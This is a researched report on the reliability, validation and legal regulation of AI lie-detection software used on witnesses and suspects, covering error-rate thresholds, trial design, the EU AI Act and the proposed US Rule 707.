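The lie detection experiments tested online volunteers and students, even where the researchers called them "judges", so they do not show whether professional judges would do better. The closest evidence in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's review concerns real judges who receive a computer's estimate of the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. A 2023 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that these scores changed some sentencing decisions but not overall imprisonment or sentence lengths. Judges used their discretion heavily, and the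 public was no safer. A risk score differs from a lie score because the judge can see most of what goes into it, such as age and past convictions. Experience alone is unlikely to make judges better than the volunteers, since police officers are not significantly better than other people at spotting lies.

### Controlling when people see the score

A court could require the judge to write down a view of the witness before seeing the score. The *Golden Balls* experiment supports this. A "very likely to steal" flag raised participants' estimates by about 21 points when it came before the clip and by about 9 when it came after. Correct flags also lost influence. Participants were right about 61% of the clips flagged "very likely to steal" when the flag came first and 47% when it came second, compared with 41% with no flag. That loss may be acceptable to a court that cares most about false positives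 and has a weak detector.

The participants only had to think of an answer before the flag appeared. Writing it down might make people hold on to it more firmly, for better or worse. Whether or not it does, anyone can compare a written view with the final decision and see what the score changed. A written view would also help a judge avoid counting a witness's long pauses twice, once from watching and once through the software. None of this is possible with a live display beside the witness box, because the label appears before anyone has had time to think about the witness's answer.

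Keeping the score from jurors altogether is the surest way to stop a false positive from influencing them, but jurors who know about the detector might guess the result. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people who knew about the software but could not get its label accused 23% of writers, compared with 19% among those who had never heard of it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the people who could not get the label believed that a random draw had blocked it. Jurors who suspect that a judge has hidden a failed test may conclude that the person tested lied.

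Withholding the score also makes people's judgments less accurate. The people who always saw the label were 56% accurate, compared with 46% for those without it, and they made barely more false accusations. If detectors improve, a court that hides their scores will lose more accuracy. Hiding the score from the jury also comes too late if the score has already led police to question a witness harder or a prosecutor to press for a plea.

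Some proposals would let a score count as long as it never decides a case alone. This rule gives less protection than it seems to, because a court has reason to admit a score only if it could change a verdict. When a score does change a verdict, it has made the difference, whatever other evidence there was. The murder case that students read in McCabe's study would have satisfied the rule, since only one of its 15 points of evidence was about lie detection. The brain scan still raised the share of guilty votes from about half to three-quarters.

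The rule would do more for decisions that rest almost entirely on the machine's result, such as dismissing a robbery report or refusing an asylum claim. A stricter version would let a flag prompt further inquiries but not count as evidence, which is roughly what the National Research Council recommended for polygraph screening. An investigator who follows up a flag can find evidence, such as a receipt, that shows it was wrong.

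### Making people answer for the score

Some evidence supports requiring an expert to explain the score and answer questions about it. In one version of McCabe's mock trial, a few sentences of cross-examination questioned the brain scan's reliability, and guilty votes fell to about the level without the scan. But this effect came from the questioning, and a party that has paid for a helpful result has little reason to raise its weaknesses itself.

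Telling judges and jurors only how accurate the detector is may not be enough. Loconte and colleagues' participants moved 22 points away from the accusations of the 54% accurate software and 17 points away from those of the 89% accurate software. They took accuracy into account, but a 5-point gap is small given that software with 54% accuracy is nearly useless. Explaining how the software reached a particular answer may not help either. Loconte and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a meta-analysis of many kinds of task, which suggests that people given an explanation perform no better than people given only the prediction.

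The opposing side's lawyers will usually have to expose those weaknesses, and they can do that well only if they can test the system. No experiment here measures how much such access helps, so the argument for it rests on reasoning. A lawyer with access could rerun the same testimony with a different camera angle or a slightly different instruction. Small changes in wording raised one language model's false positive rate from 14% to about 62%, so a label that changes after such a test deserves little weight.

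The lawyer could also run the detector on the witness's undisputed answers, such as those about her job and address. If it flagged 5 of 20 as lies, its estimated false positive rate for her would be 25%. With so few answers, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 49%, and it would probably be higher for the disputed answers, which are more stressful to give. Jurors would still learn something about this witness that they couldn't learn from an average over volunteers.

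Requiring written reasons would push judges to check the machine's label against other evidence, which is the kind of correction people can make. An appeal court can check a reason such as "I accept the label because her account conflicts with the phone records", whereas "because she seemed evasive" may just repeat what the software detected. Experiments have not tested written reasons, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy asked participants how they had used the software's flags. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said that they had trusted them or combined them with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. This matches the difference in the two groups' estimates, so people can apparently report their reliance on a machine with some accuracy when nothing depends on the answer. A judge who expects an appeal may be less candid, and juries in England and the United States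 normally give no reasons.

Logs could fill some of that gap. A useful log would record the score, the cut-off, the software version and any instructions typed into it. It would also list every earlier run on the same witness, who asked for the score, and whether the judge had written down a view by then. An appeal court could use it to spot a passing result picked from ten attempts, or a judge who often requested scores and accepted every result that indicated lying. The court could rarely tell whether the judge had overruled the right results, because that requires knowing who was lying. Logs also help only people who get as far as an appeal. Most convicted defendants in the United States plead guilty without a trial, and a defendant who does so after a failed test may never find out what the log contained.

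## What validation would be enough?

Judges and jurors can rarely tell which of a detector's results are wrong, so a court that wants to protect honest witnesses has to limit the errors before anyone sees a result. It would need a maximum false positive rate and a study showing that the detector stays below it in courtroom-like conditions. Researchers have already drawn up parts of such a standard for brain scans and for forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison.

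### Two existing yardsticks

Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, proposed testing lie detection by brain scan in the same stages as new medicines, from small studies (Phases I and II) to large controlled trials (Phase III). They judged that the method was stuck between Phase I and Phase II because the start-ups selling it could not pay for Phase III. They wanted public money for trials at several research centres. Some trials would keep the lying task the same and vary the participants, and others would do the reverse. Each would include a few liars among many honest people. Langleben and Moriarty expected the programme to involve hundreds of participants and cost millions of dollars.

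That programme would have included a direct comparison with the polygraph. Langleben, Hakun and Seelig (2021) describe a controlled blind comparison of polygraphy and fMRI on a concealed information test in *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*. They knew of only one earlier published attempt at such a comparison.

The other standard comes from PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama. Its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) covers methods that match fingerprints, bullets, bite marks and similar traces to a source. PCAST insisted that only tests on samples with known answers can show a method's error rate. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that the error rate was one in 11 million cases, because the agency knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. He had assumed that every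 mistake came to light. *Up to the Courts* describes another expert who put his error rate at zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

PCAST wrote that a method's false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps considerably lower. It also required several studies by separate groups, since error estimates can differ widely between studies. For fingerprint analysis, the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* reports that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to an FBI study, or 1 in 18 according to another laboratory's. For firearms analysis, the only suitable study put false matches at 1 in 66, and the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 46, or 2.2%. Although that is below 5 percent, the law scholar Kaye quotes PCAST's conclusion that the method still fell short.

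The 5% limit is poorly justified. According to *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017), PCAST never explained the figure, which matches a convention dating to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1920s. The limit also ignores the detection rate. A program that flags 4% of honest people and 4% of liars would pass, although its flags would be worthless. At a 5% false positive rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 if the program catches 95% of liars and 10 if it catches half.

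### How many false positives could a court permit?

PCAST later added that the acceptable error rate depends on context. A court could work out a limit from the harm that errors do. Suppose it applies Blackstone's ratio to the detector's labels and demands that at least ten of every eleven flagged speakers are lying. The odds that a flagged speaker is lying must then be at least 10 to 1. By Bayes' rule, this requires

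likelihood ratio ≥ 10 × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

Dividing the detection rate by this minimum ratio gives the highest false positive rate the court can permit. The table assumes a detector that catches 60% of lies. The last column replaces Blackstone's ratio of ten to one with Laudan's estimate that a wrongful conviction is 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. All the figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

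| Share of speakers who lie | Likelihood ratio needed for 10-to-1 odds | Highest false positive rate | Highest rate using Laudan's 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6% | 33% |
| 20% | 40 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The National Research Council reports that in polygraph studies of a single incident, the share of guilty people is often around 50% and almost always above 20%. Most people tested in real investigations are suspects, so the share of liars among ordinary witnesses could well be lower. Since nobody knows that share, a cautious court would assume it is 20% or less.

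The choice between ten and 1.8 matters just as much. If half of all speakers lied, the average text detector, with a likelihood ratio of 2.9, would qualify under Laudan's figure of 1.8 but not under ten. Engineers can't settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on how a society weighs the two kinds of wrongful verdict.

*The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* argues against any limit of this kind. Standards of proof apply to the evidence as a whole, and a single item can be useful even if it falls far short of them. In the paper's example, a test that detects 70% of true cases and has a 10% false positive rate raises a probability from 33% to 78%. A doctor would not ignore such a result, and a jury that understood its limits could also learn from it.

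That is right for jurors who know both rates and use them correctly. In the experiments so far, people who saw a detector's score overturned its correct labels about as often as its incorrect ones. A label about honesty can also decide a case by itself when the case is one person's word against another's. The ten-to-one rule is therefore a safety margin for evidence that people handle badly. A judge who applied the likelihood ratio properly and gave written reasons could defend a looser limit.

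### Setting the cut-off

Once a court has set the permitted false positive rate, engineers can look for the cut-off that meets it. They would score honest speakers who are new to the software and choose the score that only 6% or 1.5% of them exceed, depending on the permitted rate. If the detection rate at that cut-off is lower than the assumed 60%, the permitted false positive rate falls too.

A text detector with the average accuracy of 74.4% would miss about 73% of lies if it had to satisfy the ten-to-one rule. This estimate assumes that the scores of liars and honest people follow bell curves of equal width. At a 6% false positive rate, the detector catches about 40% of lies, but the rule then allows only 4% false positives. Raising the cut-off to reach 4% reduces the share of lies caught to 33%, which lowers the limit again. The detector meets the rule when its false positive rate falls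 to about 2.7%, where it catches about 27% of lies.

If only a fifth of speakers lie, the same detector has to use a cut-off that catches about 3 lies in 100. Bell curves are least reliable at such extremes, so the true figure could differ a good deal. Even so, the expense and intrusion would be hard to justify for so few detected lies.

To catch 60% of lies with 6% false positives, a detector must score a random liar above a random honest speaker about 90% of the time. With 1.5% false positives, it must do so about 96% of the time. The National Research Council found that polygraphs did so 81% to 91% of the time in the middle half of studies, and thought these figures probably overstated accuracy in real investigations.

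The Council's tables support a similar conclusion. They list false positives per liar caught, which the ten-to-one rule would limit to 0.10. When half of examinees lie, a test with the 90% figure produces 0.21 false positives per liar caught if it catches 80% of liars, and 0.07 if it catches 50%. When a tenth lie, it produces 0.18 even if it is set to catch only 20%.

A high cut-off also makes a missing flag weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 speakers lie and the detector has a 60% detection rate and a 6% false positive rate. It flags 300 liars and 30 honest people. Of the 670 speakers it doesn't flag, 200 (about 30%) are lying. Software set this way should report "no finding" instead of "truthful" for unflagged speakers. Otherwise it would label many lying witnesses truthful, including prosecution informants.

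### How many honest speakers a trial needs

A trial with no false positives does not prove that the true rate is zero. PCAST therefore wanted experts to give juries both the observed rate and an upper confidence limit, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, this limit is the true rate at which a trial would have only a 5% chance of finding that few errors or fewer.

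If the true rate is p and a trial tests n honest speakers independently, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large trials this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Honest speakers tested | Speakers wrongly flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
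| 500 | 3 | 1.55% |

A test needs at least 200 honest speakers to show that a detector's false positive rate is below 1.5%, and a good detector would probably fail a test that small. To pass, it would have to make no errors, and a detector with a true rate of 0.5% would do that only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 honest speakers, the same detector could make eight errors and still have an upper limit below 1.5%, so it would pass about 93% of the time.

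Langleben and Moriarty suggested 30 to 100 participants for each study, but even if a test flagged none of 100 honest people, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%. The National Research Council's 52 laboratory datasets on the polygraph had a median of 48 participants, liars included, and only five had 100 or more. The 56 speakers in the courtroom clips are also too few. Even if all of them had been honest and the software had flagged none, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be about 5%.

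The required number of honest speakers applies separately to each group whose error rate may differ. PCAST wanted false positive rates for the major ethnic groups as well as the whole population, as DNA analysts already provide. Developers of lie detectors should also report rates for people testifying in a second language, autistic people and people with trauma. Testing six separate groups would take at least 1,200 honest speakers, or 6,000 for a good chance of success. Fewer would be enough if some people belonged to more than one group. If a developer could not recruit enough autistic participants, for example, courts could not use the detector on autistic witnesses.

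A validation trial should count each speaker once, however many answers they give, because twenty answers from one nervous man are much weaker evidence about honest people in general than one answer each from twenty people. It should also count a speaker as a false positive if the software flags any honest answer in their testimony. If the software wrongly flags 1.5% of honest answers and its errors are independent, someone who answers 20 questions honestly has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once.

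The trial must measure the detection rate too, because the permitted false positive rate depends on it. A detector would have to catch about 132 of 200 liars for the trial to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 60% of lies.

### What the trial would have to look like

A large sample is of little use if the researchers don't know who was lying. Many experiments only tell participants to lie or be honest and trust them to obey. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues found that models tested on such data were 5.7 percentage points more accurate than models tested on verifiable statements. Participants may also slip invented details into true stories or build lies out of real memories.

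In one workable design, researchers would film a staged event, and months later lawyers would question the participants about it in a mock courtroom. Langleben and Moriarty criticise experiments in which the researcher tells people when to lie, because real liars act against the wishes of the person they deceive. Participants could instead choose for themselves whether to lie, since the recording would show which answers were false. They could also make honest mistakes after so long, so researchers would have to ask them soon after the event what they remembered and compare those accounts with their later answers.

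Honest participants also need something to lose, such as a substantial payment they would forfeit if the questioners disbelieved them. Of the laboratory polygraph studies of single incidents that the National Research Council reviewed, only one had stakes that mattered to participants' lives outside the test, and that study was too small to be useful. Researchers can't threaten volunteers with prison, so even a good trial may underestimate how often frightened, honest defendants would fail.

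Nobody who deals with the participants should know who is lying. PCAST made this a condition for forensic studies, because people who know the right answer can give it away. In a lie detection trial, a lawyer who knew might press the liars harder, and the software could learn to recognise the lawyer's tone. Liars and honest participants should also testify in the same room with the same camera.

Developers must freeze the software before the trial starts, including the cut-off and, for a language model, the exact wording of the instruction. Loconte and colleagues recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance and testing the frozen model on newly collected data. Otherwise, developers can try several versions and report the one that happened to do best. People with no stake in the result should run the trial, and a separate group should repeat it.

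A validation trial should include liars who have prepared to beat the test. Langleben and Moriarty cite a brain-scan study in which accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when participants made small hand movements. A trial could give some liars the software, several weeks to practise and a reward for passing, since a defendant with money could pay for the same preparation. Some honest participants should practise too, because coaching might make them look less natural.

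An "inconclusive" result can spare a speaker whose score is close to the cut-off from being called a liar, but it makes error rates harder to interpret. PCAST wanted juries to hear the false positive rate among conclusive results, because inconclusive ones seldom become evidence. Its extreme example was a method that returned 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. The false positive rate across all tests would be 1%, even though every conclusive result was wrong.

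Suppose the average text detector says "deceptive" only above a cut-off that 2.7% of honest speakers exceed, and "truthful" only below a matching cut-off at the other end. About 70% of speakers then get no result. The false positive rate is 2.7% among all honest speakers tested, but 9% among those who get a result. The likelihood ratio of a "deceptive" result is 10 whether or not the calculation includes people with no result, because liars and honest people are equally likely to get none. That may not be true of other detectors, so the trial should publish each rate both ways. The limits derived earlier apply to rates that count everyone tested.

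Validation can also become out of date. Singh and Devi (2026) write in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that changes in a model's training data or surroundings can alter its error rate. They report official American advice to treat forensic algorithms as instruments and to keep records of their calibration and software version. An update to a lie detector could raise honest speakers' scores above an unchanged cut-off, so courts should treat an updated version as untested.

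Repeating the whole validation trial after each software update would be expensive. Testers could instead run the new version on sealed recordings from the original trial, provided developers had never had access to them. Sealing the recordings conflicts with PCAST's demand that other scientists be able to check the data. Testers could publish some recordings and hold back others, adding new ones regularly so that developers could not gradually tune their software to the sealed set.

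### Against the accused, for the accused, or only in an investigation

The National Research Council wrote that each use of a lie detection test needs its own evaluation. The rates in the table are again calculations. The first and third rows assume a 60% detection rate, and the third also assumes that police accept flagging one honest person for each liar flagged.

| Use of the result | Error to limit | Illustrative limit |
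|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" as evidence against a defendant or defence witness | Honest speakers flagged | 6% if half of speakers lie, 1.5% if a fifth do |
| "Truthful" as evidence for a defendant | Liars who pass | 39% if 74.4% of honest people pass |
| "Deceptive" as a reason for further inquiries | Honest speakers flagged | 15% if a fifth of speakers lie, 2.5% if one in 25 does |

A lie detection system should meet every condition described above before the prosecution can use its results against a defendant. If developers can't prove its false positive rate for people like that defendant, the prosecution should not be able to use the result.

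For a result in the accused's favour, the limit comes from a juror who is 95% sure of guilt, or odds of 19 to 1. To bring those odds below the 10 to 1 threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, a passing result needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.9. If 74.4% of honest people pass, no more than about 39% of liars may pass. A trial of 100 prepared liars could support this if no more than 30 passed. But if practice helped half of liars pass, the ratio would drop to about 1.5, which is too low. A detector for this use can be less accurate, but its trials must concentrate on attempts to beat it. The limit also holds only if the defendant gets a single registered test.

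A limit on use in investigations can be stricter than a limit on use in court. At the official Spanish rate of one false report in 25, a system like Veripol would need a false positive rate of 2.5% or lower to avoid flagging more honest complainants than liars. Investigators also need rules for acting on a flag. Police should not use one to pressure a suspect, because a false flag can prompt a false confession, and Kassin (2025) reviews evidence that such a confession can then corrupt the other evidence.

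### How far published systems fall short

None of the automated systems described so far meets these conditions. The average text detector has a false positive rate of roughly 25.6%, which is over four times the 6% limit and 17 times the 1.5% limit. Raising the cut-off would lower the rate, but few studies report results at a high cut-off. A court also cannot assume that one detector will perform like another at a high cut-off. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the polygraph detected anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars in different laboratory studies.

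Supporters of the polygraph's comparison question test now put its accuracy at 90% or better, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the National Research Council's review. If the test is exactly 90% accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 9, just short of the 10 needed when half of examinees lie. The Council, however, had concluded that the true error rate was unknown.

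Recognition tests come closest, with a likelihood ratio of 14 in the mock-crime experiments that Ben-Shakhar and colleagues describe. Those experiments included only 208 innocent people, so the upper limit on the 6% false positive rate is between 9% and 10%, which would lower the ratio to about 9. They were also polygraph tests of knowledge, so the result does not apply to software that judges whether a witness's whole account is honest.

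### Could real cases supply the ground truth?

Staged events can't reproduce the fear of a real trial, so a court would also want evidence from real cases. The National Research Council found only seven field studies of the polygraph that met its minimum standards, with between 25 and 122 tests each. It thought even these probably overstated accuracy, partly because researchers could include only cases where the truth eventually became clear, and those may be the easy ones. A test result can also affect the investigation that is later used to check whether the test was right. Medicine has the same problem when a scan prompts the tests that confirm a diagnosis, and new medical tests seldom do as well in ordinary use as in their first evaluations.

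Police and courts could avoid part of this problem by letting researchers score recorded interviews and seal the results. The researchers would run a fixed version of the software on each recording, and no investigator or lawyer could react to the score or use it to choose which statements to check. Months or years later, phone records, security footage or DNA might show whether a disputed statement was true.

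This design would measure false positives much better than detection rates. If footage proves a disputed statement true, the speaker was almost certainly honest. If it proves the statement false, the speaker may have lied or been mistaken. Interviews with suspects whom DNA later cleared would be especially valuable, because they show innocent people denying a serious accusation. Researchers would have to leave out any false confessions, since those are not honest statements.

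Finding 200 such people could take years, and finding enough for each smaller group could take far longer. Statements that cameras or phones can confirm also differ from accounts of what happened between two people in a private room, where a court has the least other evidence. Loconte and colleagues describe the conflict between realistic lies and verifiable ones as unresolved. Researchers could use real cases to test whether the false positive rate from a staged trial holds for frightened people, but they would still have to estimate the detection rate mostly from staged events.

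## What rules apply now, and what rules have been proposed?

Neither European Union law nor American evidence law sets a maximum false positive rate for lie detectors. The EU has placed duties on developers and public bodies that apply before any case begins, but it has postponed most of them until December 2027. American evidence rules apply only when someone offers a detector's score to a court, and a draft rule on AI output has stalled.

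### How the EU classifies lie detectors

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates an AI system according to its developer's intended purpose. The Act bans a few uses and allows others, which it calls "high-risk", if developers and users meet certain duties. The high-risk list includes AI systems that migration, asylum and border authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" (European Union, 2024). It has a matching entry for law enforcement and another for systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law to them. A detector sold to judges for assessing witnesses would probably fall under the judges' entry.

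The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, lists voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets micro-expressions, body language or speech cues among the "similar tools". The list does not include software that analyses only written words. The Commission places systems that judge a witness's credibility from the consistency of her statements under a different entry, on the reliability of evidence, which applies only once a criminal investigation or prosecution is open. A program like Veripol, which helped police decide whether to believe a robbery report in the first place, could arguably fall under neither entry.

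Developers can claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work. The Commission says this exemption doesn't cover tools that read a suspect's face or pupils during questioning, and that a developer can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to review the result. But the lie-detector entry doesn't cover a tool that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone or speaking pace without concluding anything about truthfulness, even though an officer who believes that liars speak faster would infer lying from a flagged increase in pace. Such a tool might still count as emotion recognition, which is high-risk under another entry.

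The emotion recognition entry also matters for private users. The lie-detector entries cover only public authorities and those acting on their behalf, not a defendant who buys his own test or a lawyer who runs TruthOrLie on a deposition. The emotion recognition entry has no such limit, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so neither type of entry would cover a program that scores transcripts for a private user.

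Chatbots are even harder to regulate. Their developers don't sell them as lie detectors, so they aren't classed as high-risk on that ground. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's legal duties. If a judge pasted testimony into a chatbot and asked whether the witness was lying, the court might have to document and test the system, but nobody would know unless the judge mentioned it.

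### What the high-risk duties would guarantee

| Articles of the AI Act | Developer's duty | Effect on a lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights | False accusations of honest people would be an obvious one |
| 10 | Use suitable, representative data and check it for bias | Developers should notice, for example, that clips of women carry the "lie" label more often |
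| 11 and 12 | Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs | An inspector could find out how the system worked and when police used it |
| 13 | Tell users about the system's accuracy and limits | Police would see the error rates that the developer chose to measure |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | An officer could disregard a "deceptive" label |
| 15 | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it | The Act gives no minimum figure |

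Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, considers this framework more coherent than the American one because it applies before anyone uses the system and doesn't depend on a defendant's objection. She proposes that courts turn the duties into rules of evidence. For instance, a judge would presume that the output is inadmissible if the developer had not produced the technical documentation. The Act itself doesn't tell courts what evidence to admit.

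The Act's rules on lie detectors are weaker than they look, because a developer can comply with every article and still sell a poor test. For example, the declared accuracy figure need not show how many honest people the test wrongly flags as lying. The Act as adopted also lets developers of police lie detectors check their own compliance, without an outside laboratory. Article 14 requires a reviewer who can override the machine and knows that people tend to trust it too much, but experiments on oversight suggest that the hard part is knowing which labels to override.

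Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, including who will be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do if it does. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. If the police dismissed a robbery report after software flagged it as false, the complainant could ask what part the software had played. The right would be less useful to a suspect who confessed after being told he had failed a lie detection test, because the police may not have made a decision that he could ask them to explain.

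These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### What the EU bans, and what it leaves to national law

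Since February 2025 the Act has banned a practice related to lie detection, the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used software to look for fear in a worker's face during a theft inquiry would probably break this rule, but a police officer who used it on the same worker at the station would not. The 2026 amendments kept the ban and added two more, neither of them about lie detection, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

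Being on the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't make a lie detector lawful. The entries for police and border authorities apply only "in so far as" EU or national law permits the use, and the European Commission reads those words as leaving other restrictions in place. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that polygraph results are worthless as evidence, and the AI Act doesn't require German courts to abandon that position. Belgian courts, by contrast, have heard evidence from police polygraphers.

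### The stalled American rule on AI evidence

In the United States, the rule on expert witnesses (Rule 702) covers an expert who relies on a lie detector, but it doesn't clearly cover software output presented without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony. Similarly, a paralegal who knew nothing about software could describe the red bars an app displayed while a witness spoke. A judge could still exclude that testimony as unfairly prejudicial, or because the jury decides whether witnesses are honest, but no rule would require the app to be reliable.

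The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The draft, published that August, would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" output offered without an expert if a person giving the same opinion would have had to be an expert.

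Reactions to the proposed rule were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI output without experts. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote in support of the rule in response to the many negative comments. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) liked the aim but thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. That worry has some basis, since a rule explaining how to get AI output admitted without an expert may tempt parties not to call one.

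On 7 May 2026 the committee considered a redraft under which a party offering AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only "in exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to notify its opponent in advance. The redraft replaces "machine-generated", which most commenters found too broad, with a definition of artificial intelligence that covers any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition is wide enough to cover Veripol's word counts and computer-scored polygraphs, but not polygraph charts that an examiner reads by eye.

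The committee then held back the redraft so that technology experts could examine it at the autumn meeting and help decide whether a rule was necessary. It was also considering a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026).

The committee scheduled that meeting for 15 October in Boston. Rule 707 could not have taken effect there, because the committee had already agreed that the revised text would need a new round of public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that a rule in any form was more than three years away.

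### A lie-detector score under the redraft

If the redraft became law and a prosecutor offered as evidence a detector's "deceptive, 82%" label for an alibi witness, the judge would be expected to usually consider the factors listed in the committee's note. Current detectors would do poorly on nearly all of them.

The training data should represent the population involved in the case. No published detector comes with error rates for autistic witnesses or witnesses who speak through an interpreter. The system should also have been validated in circumstances similar to the case, but most of the evidence comes from hotel reviews and volunteers. The judge should ask whether the system keeps records and whether others can reproduce its output, which may be difficult with a chatbot because it may answer differently the second time. The judge should also ask whether people independent of the developer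 have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it.

Courts have disagreed about access to other forensic software. Afroze notes that two older rulings, in California and Pennsylvania, let developers of DNA analysis programs keep their source code secret, but a 2021 New Jersey decision ordered disclosure to the defence under a protective order. The redraft would not compel disclosure, but developers who refused would have reason to expect courts to exclude their software's results.

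The committee thinks a judge should usually exclude a system's results when nobody can explain how it reaches them, unless an expert and validation studies show that its error rate is low. The note doesn't define "low" or separate false positives from missed lies. A judge might reasonably regard a 10% false positive rate as low, but at that rate, if a fifth of speakers lie and the detector catches 60% of them, four in ten of the people it flags are honest. Out of 1,000 speakers, it would flag 120 liars and 80 honest people.

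A score that met the standard could also reach the jury without expert testimony, because the expert might persuade the judge before trial and never appear in front of the jurors. The committee recognises the problem and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the October symposium to consider whether anyone can properly test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The concern is serious for lie detectors, because a few sentences of cross-examination cancelled the effect of the brain scan in McCabe's mock trial.

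Bellin looks for an answer in the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court because the other side can't question whoever made them. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. That could equally be a reason to exclude the software's statement.

Rule 707 would also leave some uses of lie detection in court uncovered. With a few exceptions, the federal evidence rules don't apply to search warrants, bail hearings, grand juries or sentencing. A score could therefore help to justify a search or lengthen a sentence without meeting any reliability standard in those rules. Constitutional limits would still apply, but they can be loose. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to see a secret algorithm's estimate of the risk that a man would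 reoffend, partly because the estimate had not decided the sentence. A court could use the same reasoning to allow a "deceptive" label on an offender's expression of remorse. Rule 707 also wouldn't bind state courts, where most American criminal trials take place.

### Guidance elsewhere

Courts elsewhere have mostly general principles. The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems recommends that users stay in control of the tools and that outsiders be able to audit them. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals include similar principles on accuracy, transparency and human decision-making. Neither document is legally binding, and a judge could sincerely claim to follow both while consulting a deception score.

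England and Wales have firmer rules, though these concern the polygraph. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, the authorities can require certain sex offenders to take polygraph tests after release from prison, and Parliament later extended testing to some terrorist and domestic abuse offenders. The 2007 Act bars prosecutors from using what offenders say during the test, or their bodily reactions, as evidence against them in a criminal trial, but probation officers can still act on what they learn. Separate guidance makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for whatever they produce with AI and advises them against relying on AI for legal analysis.

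India has the most detailed rules on consent. When its Supreme Court barred forced tests in 2010, it told investigators to follow the National Human Rights Commission's guidelines for the polygraph. A suspect must have access to a lawyer, be told of the test's possible physical, emotional and legal effects, and give consent in front of a magistrate. An independent body, such as a hospital, should carry out the test with a lawyer present. These safeguards would need rewriting for software that scores a recording without the suspect's knowledge.

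### Four proposals, tested against police use

Proposals for lie detectors range from banning them to letting judges decide case by case. They differ most in how they would treat people who may never get a judge's ruling on the machine, such as a robbery victim whom the police disbelieve or a defendant who pleads guilty after failing a test.

| Proposal | Supporters | Police and pre-trial use |
|---|---|---|
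| Outright ban | Digital-rights groups, mainly for borders and policing | Illegal, if anyone finds out |
| Approval before sale | Greely and Illes (2007) | Limited to approved products and purposes |
| Case-by-case decisions by judges | Much of the legal profession, with or without Rule 707 | Mostly untouched |
| Investigation only | Close to the National Research Council's advice on screening | Allowed |

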